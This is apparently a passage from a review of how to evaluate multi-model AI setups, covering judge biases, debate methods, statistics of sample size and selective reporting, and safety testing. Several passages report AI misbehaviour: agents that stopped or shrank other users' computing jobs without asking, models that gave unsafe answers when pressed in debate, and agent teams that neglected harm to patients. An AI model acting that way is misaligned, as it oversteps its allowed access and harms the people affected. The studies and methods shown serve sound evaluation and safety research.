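All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked those answers first overall. Qwen almost never ranked its own answers first, but it placed them a little higher than the other judges did. A judge's win rate for its own answers is therefore a poor measure of self-preference.

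The comparison shows that judges disagree about their own work, but it doesn't show which judgments are right. Doctors had not finished their blinded review of the answers when the paper came out. GPT-5.6 Sol may have valued something in its own answers that the other judges wrongly ignored, though a gap of nearly three places out of eight makes that hard to believe.

Awuni and colleagues used the same idea to study judges' preference for related models. They used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge graded its own answers. On 194 prompts, four judges compared every pairing of the families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. In each comparison, the judge split one point between the two answers. The table shows the average share, as a percentage, for two of the families.

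| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Own judge's support for this family | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| Own judge's support for the other families | 46.0 | 50.1 |
| Apparent preference | +16.0 | −0.4 |
| Other judges' support for this family | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| Corrected preference | +7.6 | +7.6 |

When the answers were held fixed and only the judge changed, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points, and controlling for the human verdicts barely changed the estimate, although those verdicts were noisy. The apparent preference, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's answers were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular. Across the families, it almost perfectly tracked quality (a correlation of 0.95).

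#### A benchmark with little visible bias

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about CAREBench, a set of 500 prompts with replies scored by three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude's score counts for 70% of the total, and the two Claude models did best, so a reader might suspect favouritism. The researchers therefore recalculated the results with each judge alone, with all three weighted equally, and with Claude left out. They found no strong pattern of self-preference, and the ranking of models was mostly stable except when Gemini was the only judge. Gemini's scores also agreed least with people's.

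Their own statistical analysis did find a modest bias. With each judge's strictness and each model's quality held constant, the odds that a judge would fail a reply were about 30% lower if the reply came from a model in the judge's own family. A reply with a 30% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance under a related one.

The judge's bias hardly affects the CAREBench ranking, because the models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. Multi-model setups usually differ from their controls by only a few points, so the same bias could determine whether adding a reviewer appears to help.

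#### Where the preference comes from

Familiar text may explain much of judges' preference for answers from related models. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, each token of a related model's answer was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judges as each token of an unrelated model's. Including predictability in the analysis reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability was the cause.

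Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated the task 30 times, and then rated all the selections with no names attached. The models had recognisably different tastes, but self-preference was close to zero on a seven-point scale once the analysis allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Including them produced a small preference of 0.18 points in the main analysis but no significant effect in a more flexible one.

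The findings are compatible if judges respond mainly to how an answer is written and whether they agree with its claims, because selections from a fixed list contain no writing style or claims to judge. Most multi-model setups produce ordinary text, so testers should expect the bias in their own results.

### Length, order and labels

LLM judges usually favour longer answers. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. Some of that rise is probably deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A reviewer's requests for more detail and caveats tend to make a report longer, so the judge may score it higher even if it is no more accurate.

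Longer replies can also score worse. On CAREBench, the replies that failed were generally longer, whether LLM judges or humans graded them, because models often wrote at length when they went along with a dangerous request.

The order in which two answers appear can affect a judge's verdict more than their content does. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the answers in a pair, the AI judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so these judges must often have been choosing by position. They picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. With such judges, a test that always showed the multi-model answer first would produce a large false gain. The four model families date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent, but a tester can easily check by running each comparison in both orders.

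Telling judges who wrote an answer can also shift their scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label moved the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

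When Ansari and colleagues showed the actual names of the models, self-preference instead fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Perhaps a model doesn't always recognise its own product name, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Hiding the names left nearly all of the self-preference in place. Blinding is still worth doing because it is easy and removes the effect of labels, but it can't stop a judge from preferring text that resembles its own.

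Labels can also distort the review step. If model A is asked to check "your draft" and model B is asked to check "another model's draft", B may be stricter simply because of the wording. A fair comparison uses the same neutral wording for both.

### Why nine judges can be worth only two

A panel of judges from different developers helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. The same limit applies when models vote on answers.

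Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of short statements. For each pair, the judge had to say whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is zero, nine judges count as nine. If it is one, they count as one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

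Adding more judges would hardly help. Five judges with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. A panel of seven, made up of the best judge from each family, was equivalent to 1.93. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Using a judge from an outside company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

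The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best member using the same answers, which slightly inflates its accuracy. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that this figure would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

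Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. The formula compares models in pairs, so it can't show how often the whole panel is wrong together.

A panel of judges also can't remove a bias that all its members share. If every judge favours long answers, adding judges only makes a longer answer's win look more certain.

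### A grading procedure

If there is an answer key or a good set of tests, the tester should use it, save every raw output, and read some of the rejected answers from each arm. These steps would catch most of the problems above in open-ended work.

1. Choose a judge from a developer with no model in any arm, and use it for every arm. Barring judges only from their own models' answers can mean that different judges grade different arms, so a difference in strictness may look like a difference in quality. Give the judge a reference answer or a checklist if there is one.
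2. Hide the labels. Remove model names, the reviewer's comments and any formatting that only one arm uses. Set the same length limit for all arms, and report the average length of each arm's answers.
3. Show each pair of answers in both orders. Count a reversed verdict as a tie and report how many there were. If most verdicts reverse, the judge is unsuitable.
4. Have at least two people grade a random sample without labels. Report how often they agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with them, separately for each arm. A judge could agree with people on 90% of answers in both arms and still be biased, if its mistakes favour the multi-model setup in one arm and count against the single model in the other.
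5. Grade everything again with a second judge from another outside developer, and publish both sets of results. If the gain appears under only one judge, people should grade the answers on which the two judges disagree before anyone credits the second model.

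## Anecdotes, selective reporting and sample size

Careful grading can confirm that a second model caught a real mistake, but not how often it does so or at what cost. Users and vendors of multi-model setups often report that "the second model caught a mistake the first one missed". Before treating such a report as evidence of reliability, a reader needs to know:

1. how many outputs the second model reviewed, because one catch in ten reviews is very different from one in ten thousand
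2. how many of its alarms were false, because someone has to check each one and the first model may damage good work in response
3. which mistakes it missed
4. whether a second look by the first model would have caught the same mistake
5. who chose the case, and from how many

In the first run of Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that a fresh Claude session missed, and Claude found 21 that GPT-5.4 missed. Someone could therefore have reported 29 true anecdotes in favor of adding GPT-5.4 to Claude, or 21 in favor of the reverse. Another Claude session found eight errors that the first had missed, so running the same model again would also have produced eight anecdotes. GPT-5.4 and the first Claude session missed 65 of the same errors. On average, nearly three quarters of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error, although some of those may have been real,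 unplanted errors.

### Two public examples

The launch post for Rubber Duck, GitHub's reviewing agent, describes three bugs the agent caught. In the first, a proposed job scheduler would start and immediately exit without running anything. The second was a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of four categories from every search. In the third, new code no longer wrote data that three files still relied on.

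The other example comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a new model's review of code that other AI tools had already scanned. Those tools, including AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had prompted between two and three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. In May 2026, the project received a report from Mythos, an Anthropic model that few people could use at the time. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's security team accepted one of them.

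The next release, seven weeks later, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found six of them, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026).

| What a reader needs to know | Rubber Duck's three catches | The Mythos scan of curl |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work reviewed | Not given | 178,000 lines of code |
| False alarms | Not given | Of five claimed vulnerabilities, three false positives and one ordinary bug |
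| Misses | Not given | Probably most of the 17 other vulnerabilities in the next release |
| Second look by the earlier model | Not tested | No controlled test |
| Who chose the case | GitHub, which sells the product | The project's lead developer, who later published the full report |

The curl example is much more informative, mainly because someone other than the vendor counted all the findings. Its weakness is that it has no control for scanning again with the same model, so some of the apparent benefit of using a different model may come from the repeat scan. AISLE had already scanned curl before Mythos did, and it still found new vulnerabilities afterwards, though it may also have improved its tools in the meantime.

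GitHub's post on Rubber Duck supports its case with benchmark scores as well as anecdotes. But when GitHub added the reverse pairing in May, with Claude reviewing GPT's work, it promised that the review would catch the same kinds of problems and included no new figures in the announcement.

Even when every result is reported, the success rate depends on what counts as a catch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. The developers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The service was right 91% of the time if any real problem counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. The project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which probably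 lowered the second figure.

The scheduler example is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can find a serious design mistake in Claude's work, and it suggests a kind of task worth testing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### How the best of 20 settings comes to look good

People can select favorable benchmark results just as they can select anecdotes. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a debate system on the same 100 questions, and none is truly better or worse than the single model. Each version differs from the single model on about ten questions, sometimes right where the single model is wrong and sometimes the reverse.

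Each of those ten differences is effectively a coin flip, so gains and losses cancel out on average, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 questions. The highest of 20 independent results lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore look about six points better than the single model (1.87 × 3.16 = 5.9), even though its expected lead on new questions is zero.

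The same thing happens when a team chooses among runs. In an earlier preprint, Song reported that Claude reviewed work better in a fresh session than in the conversation that had produced it, with a *p*-value of 0.008. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true effect. That test used only the first of three runs, and with all the usable runs the *p*-value was 0.26, which is no real evidence of a difference.

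Researchers are also free to choose their benchmarks and baselines. Zhang and colleagues complain that papers on debate rarely use the same datasets. The original paper on one method, Multi-Persona, compared it with step-by-step prompting on a single dataset, which the same researchers had introduced. When Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods with GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a plain request for an answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, in line with earlier papers. Most of that advantage disappeared once they asked the single model to reason step by step. The Exchange-of-Thought paper had reported that its method beat step-by-step prompting. On GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, Zhang and colleagues could reproduce this with only one of their four models.

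Choosing a subset of tasks can also create a gain. GitHub found that Sonnet with Rubber Duck scored 4.8% higher than Sonnet alone on "the hardest problems identified across three trials". The post doesn't explain how GitHub identified them. If it picked problems that Sonnet had failed and used the same trials for Sonnet's score, some of those failures were bad luck, and a fresh run of Sonnet alone would also have scored higher.

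### A debate method that went from worst to best

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known example of how much one setting can matter. It compared several debate and non-debate methods using GPT-3.5. In Multi-Persona, an "angel" agent proposes an answer, a "devil" agent disagrees, and a judge decides. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, Multi-Persona's best configuration scored 58%, the lowest of seven methods. Medprompt, which combines several answers without debate, scored highest with 65%.

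They then instructed the devil to agree with the other agent a given percentage of the time. Raising that percentage improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15% on 376 questions, which they describe as a subset of MedQA. At 90%, Multi-Persona beat every other method on the full MedQA.

Smit and colleagues conclude that debate is harder to tune than other methods but not necessarily worse. The size of the improvement supports this conclusion, because the best of 20 settings with no real effect would have looked only about five points better on 376 questions, even if 30% of the answers had differed between settings. The improvement also has a plausible explanation, since the original devil contradicted right answers as well as wrong ones, and the debate left Multi-Persona less accurate than the angel's first answer. The new setting also worked with GPT-4.

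But the final ranking is less certain than the improvement. If the tuning questions came from the test set, as the description suggests, up to 30% of the questions in the final comparison had already been used to choose the setting. The non-debate methods got no comparable extra tuning, and several of the top methods were within a few points of one another. The setting didn't transfer well to another model, Mixtral 8x7B. Multi-Persona did worse with more agreement on CIAR, a set of 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions.

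The original Multi-Persona was therefore almost certainly badly tuned, but the method's first place may be partly due to selection. The result is also odd evidence for debate, because the method improved on medical questions when its agents mostly stopped disagreeing.

Before adding the new instruction, Smit and colleagues had run a more careful test. They chose each method's settings by its average score on two datasets, then tested those settings on a third of the same type. The results showed that settings that do best on one dataset can't be relied on to do best on the next. On medical questions, self-consistency and Medprompt did best, and Multi-Persona was the only method that didn't beat a single agent. On the other datasets, only Multi-Persona and self-consistency kept up with single agents.

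Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding agents or rounds would make debate outperform the baselines. On three benchmarks it mostly didn't, though Exchange-of-Thought overtook step-by-step prompting on GSM8K as the number of agents rose from three to nine. They didn't vary how readily agents agree, so the original debate procedure might still improve with the kind of tuning that helped Multi-Persona.

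#### Equal tuning and fresh tasks

The remedy is to give every arm the same tuning effort and then test on tasks that nobody used for tuning. With 500 questions, a team could set aside 300 at the start and tune on the other 200, giving each arm, including the single-model vote, the same number of attempts to improve its prompts and settings. It would then fix one version of each arm and run it on the 300.

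Testing the winning prompt on fresh tasks removes the part of its lead that came from luck. Both systems also need equal tuning, because 20 attempts may find a truly better prompt for the two-model system, and the single model might have improved just as much with 20 attempts of its own.

### Testing the difference question by question

In the invented 500-question test, adding model B as a reviewer repaired 40 wrong answers and damaged 16 right ones, which raised the score from 400 to 424. The other 444 results stayed the same, so they don't help show which system is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 56 changes. If review had no effect on average, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or damage, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 16, in either direction, would be about 0.002. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gain.

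The same setup answered only three more questions correctly than three votes by A, 424 to 421. Suppose review was right and the vote wrong on 27 questions, and the reverse on 24. The *p*-value would then be about 0.8, so a difference of this size would be unsurprising if the two methods were equally good.

The test needs the result for each question, because totals alone don't show how many answers changed. A tester who treated 400 and 424 as scores from separate sets of questions would get a *p*-value of about 0.05 instead of 0.002. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two systems answer the same questions. Questions hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and pairing removes the noise from this shared difficulty. In the invented example, an unpaired test would need about 2.6 times as many questions to be equally precise.

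#### No significant difference does not mean equal

Review scored 0.6 points higher than voting, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.4 (*p* = 0.8). This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because review could plausibly be three points better, which might be worth paying for, or two points worse.

To show that two systems are practically equal, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference can be without mattering, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance this way. With a limit of one point, the test would need at least 3,900 questions for the interval to extend no more than a point either side of the measured difference.

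Sample size matters as much for claims against multi-model setups as for claims in their favour. A small study that finds no significant benefit from a second model may have been too small to detect one.

### How many questions are enough

The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the one an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

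√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. On the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the standard error is 1.1 points. The table also shows the standard error of a paired difference when two systems get different results on 10% of questions, and how good the best of 20 settings would look if none of them improved accuracy.

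| Questions | Standard error of an 80% score | Standard error of a paired difference | Apparent gain of the best of 20 useless settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 1,319 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many questions, so a tester should calculate the necessary number before starting. If the two systems differ on 10% of questions, a test needs about 300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points, and about 2,000 for a gain of two points. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing such tests, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language-processing test sets are too small to reliably detect the gains that papers claim.

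#### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running 100 questions five times gives 500 answers but still tests only 100 questions. If those questions happen to suit debate, they will suit it in every run. In the extreme case, 500 runs on one bug would show very precisely how often a reviewer finds that bug, but almost nothing about how often it finds other bugs.

Miller separates the two sources of noise. Let *V* be the variance in difficulty between questions and *W* the average variance between answers to the same question. With *K* answers to each of *n* questions, the variance of the average score is

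(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

Adding questions reduces the whole variance, but running each question more times reduces only the *W*/*K* term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the answers to each question, then treat each question as one observation. Song does this by using 30 artifacts, rather than 900 review sessions, as the observations in its test.

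Lowering the temperature until every run agrees doesn't remove the noise from the score. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, a score based on one answer per question at temperature zero is exactly as noisy as one based on a single randomly sampled answer per question. The variation between runs becomes variation between questions, which repeating the runs can't reduce.

Related questions cause the same problem. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, where many questions share a reading passage, the standard error tripled. Understated standard errors are apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical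 evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Registering the plan in advance

A tester can limit selective reporting by publishing a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan should specify the main claim, the arms, the tasks and their number, the grading method, and the rules for excluding failed runs. It should also limit how many settings the tester may try for each arm. The tester can still explore the data afterwards, but should label those results as exploratory.

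*The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a study of debate on 300 scientific claims, shows one benefit of registering a study plan in advance. The plan included a test of whether an automatic score would agree with human ratings. The human raters agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so the paper reported the test as inconclusive. Without a registered plan, a less careful team could have dropped the test and no reader would have noticed.

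Registration doesn't prevent mistakes. Chen registered a plan and still had to correct both the grading program and the method of calculating correlations. Chen also discloses, as few papers do, what all the runs cost, including exploratory and abandoned ones. The total was about $560, of which the reported experiments accounted for about $270.

#### Correcting for many comparisons

If a team makes 20 independent comparisons with no true effects and calls any *p*-value below 0.05 significant, it has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Holm correction, which both Song and *The Reasoning Trap* use, lowers that chance to 5% or less. The team sorts its *p*-values from smallest to largest. To count as significant, the smallest has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The team stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

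The gain of 40 repairs against 16 damaged answers would narrowly pass as the best of 20 comparisons, where the limit is 0.0025, but narrowly fail as the best of 30. The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including the ones it left out of the report, which is another reason to register them. The correction doesn't adjust the size of the winning gain, so the team still needs fresh tasks to estimate that.

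#### Results that nobody publishes

Selection can also happen across a whole field, even if no single team does anything wrong. If 20 teams each try one useless setting on 100 questions and only the team with the best result writes a paper, readers see the same false six-point gain.

Publication bias also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a second model truly raises accuracy by one percentage point, and many teams test it on 100 questions where adding it changes 10% of the results. A gain must reach about 6.2 points to be statistically significant. If only significant gains are published, every published figure will be at least six times the true gain.

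Machine learning has no general register of experiments like those for clinical trials, so unreported results are hard to count and the evidence of selective reporting is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues describe a narrow choice of benchmarks and baselines, which could result from selective reporting or from carelessness about controls. The bias needn't always favour debate, because surprising failures can also attract attention, and Zhang and colleagues call their own negative finding "astonishing".

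Repeating an experiment on a larger sample is a better guide than guessing about unpublished work. Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' debate experiment on 1,319 problems instead of 100, and debate's lead over a vote among three answers shrank from four points to half a point.

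## Testing claims about safety and rare failures

A second model can make a system more accurate without making it safer. Suppose a coding assistant gets 1,000 of every 10,000 tasks wrong, and one of those mistakes deletes a customer's database. Adding a reviewer model cuts the mistakes to 700, which raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, but database deletions triple from one to three because the reviewer's feedback often includes instructions to clear out old files.

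*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) documents a case in which a score rewarded bad conduct. AI agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget, and agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Runs where this happened usually scored higher on the value of the work completed.

A safety test therefore needs to report more than accuracy:

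- missed harm, the share of harmful requests or actions that get through
- false alarms, the share of harmless work that the system blocks
- how severe the failures are
- how the system behaves on inputs that someone chose to make it fail

Suppose 20 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 18 harmful requests, lets two through and blocks about 200 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 98.0%, which is lower than the 99.8% that a reviewer would score if it never blocked anything.

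Adding a second reviewer with the same error rates changes the results as follows, if the two err independently.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 2% |
| Block if either reviewer objects | 1% | 4% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 0.04% |

Each rule lowers one error rate and raises the other. A company that reports only that missed harm fell from 10% to 1% leaves out that false alarms doubled. A single reviewer with stricter instructions might produce the same changes, so the fair comparison is with one reviewer adjusted to block 4% of harmless requests. The gain would also be smaller if the two reviewers shared failures, like those in the Hull study.

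Whether two reviewers fail independently on ordinary requests matters less when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker will search for a request that gets past both. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and an attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100. In a fair test, the attackers know how each system works and get the same number of attempts against each.

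### How many trials a rare failure needs

Seeing no failures is weak evidence that failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

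Comparing two systems takes even more. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² trials.

| True fall in the failure rate | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect an improvement. If the second model prevents half of the failures and never causes a new one, about 1,600 shared tasks are enough to detect the fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Sharing tasks helps much less if failures occur at random, because the two systems will then usually fail on different tasks.

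Testers who can't run thousands of trials can grade the severity of failures instead of counting only disasters. A coding assistant may delete a database in one of every 10,000 tasks but run a risky command without checking it in one of every ten. A few hundred tasks would show whether a reviewer halves the second rate. The result is useful only if the milder failures have the same causes as the serious ones. Otherwise, a reviewer might stop most of the careless commands and still miss the rare one that deletes a database. Many small improvements can also outweigh a disaster in the average severity, so testers need to report the worst cases separately.

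Testers can also choose hard cases. If a set of difficult tasks raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%, detecting a halving takes 430 trials per arm instead of 4,700. The test is less realistic, however, and converting its result into a failure rate for customers requires knowing how often such cases come up. The reviewer may also be better at catching failures the testers thought of than failures nobody anticipated.

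### RedDebate

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most direct claims that debate produces safer answers. The study gave groups of three small models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, as well as CoSafe dialogues that approach harmful subjects indirectly. The models answered in three rounds and could read one another's answers. In the most successful version, another agent questioned them about their answers. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded every answer.

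The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. Group 1 contained versions of Mistral, Llama and Phi, and group 2 contained versions of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1.

| System | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique using written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
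| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| The same debate with written lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| The same debate with automatic blocking | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Debate did better than unaided revision in every column. Compared with self-critique, in which each model revises its answer using human-written rules, debate alone did better on CoSafe but much worse on HarmBench. Debate did better than self-critique on HarmBench only with a memory. After each debate that produced an unsafe answer, a model wrote a lesson that the debaters could consult on later requests. In the last row, the software turned these lessons into rules that reject similar requests before the debaters answer.

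Extra attempts don't explain debate's advantage over a single answer. When the models in group 2 each gave five independent answers, 42.7% were unsafe on average, compared with 28.9% in debate without memory. Even if a judge had always picked a safe answer when one of the five was safe, 29.7% of its picks would have been unsafe.

Asad and colleagues also matched debate and self-critique on output tokens. Self-critique produced about 35% fewer tokens per turn, so they let it keep revising until the totals were nearly equal. It still did worse than three rounds of debate, and Qwen needed up to nine revisions to come close. But the debaters probably had memory in this comparison, since self-critique clearly beat debate without memory on HarmBench. Matching output tokens also leaves out the compute used to read the other models' answers.

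The memory may improve safety more than the debate does. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, another set of harmful requests, fell from 41.5% to 6.5% when it answered alone, in one round, with lessons from the HarmBench debates. Lessons from Qwen's own failures might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test them.

Another weakness is that the study used LlamaGuard both to choose which debates produced lessons and to grade the results, so the system could have learned to give answers that LlamaGuard labels safe, even when they aren't. Asad and colleagues compared LlamaGuard's labels with human ones on a sample of answers and judged it reliable, so this problem is less likely to explain such large effects.

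Debate also made some replies less safe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies and then gave unsafe ones when other agents pressed them. Asad and colleagues value this as a way to find weaknesses, which is reasonable in testing, but a product that showed users the final answer would expose them to the unsafe replies.

They report that models with memory still rarely refused harmless questions. With the automatic blocking, Qwen gave no unsafe answers to the 400 HarmBench requests, though that result is also consistent with an unsafe-answer rate of up to about 0.75% on similar requests.

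The claim would be much stronger if self-critique had the same memory and questioner, and if the memory was fixed before testing on new requests. People, or a classifier that didn't help write the lessons, should grade the final answers. A test on stronger models would need the same controls. Grok 4's unsafe answers fell from 5.5% in the first round of a debate to 0.5% in the third, but that experiment didn't test Grok revising its answers alone.

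### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team can be less safe than one of its members working alone. It builds on a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who reported that organisations of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned with their developers' intentions.

In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In one arm, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

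| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The strongest model had the largest gap here. But when agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. A safety test of a model working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and a test of the team on one task may not predict its behaviour on another.

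Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the team, but after the analysis allowed for those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

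This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models. The best single remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file. This worked most reliably when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. Simply mentioning safety can't explain the improvement, because the controls included a single agent instructed to take responsibility for safety.

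About 30 runs per arm were enough because the gaps were large and the score measured the share of cases caught, not just success or failure. The researchers also compared the 10th percentile of each arm's safety scores and mostly found the same pattern. With 30 runs, the 10th percentile is roughly the third-worst result, so it can't reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

The tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the results partly measure the agents' priorities. For example, a program can catch more sepsis by treating more patients, which costs more. All the models were from Anthropic, and each team used copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a different model would make a better safety lead.

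### Separate agents sharing a resource

Paliskara's team studied what happens when several people each have their own agent and the agents draw on one shared resource. They compared this with a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings: a computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes waiting for release. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, either as a percentage of the best possible outcome or as the percentage of cases that succeeded.

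| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, patient facts arriving over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% |

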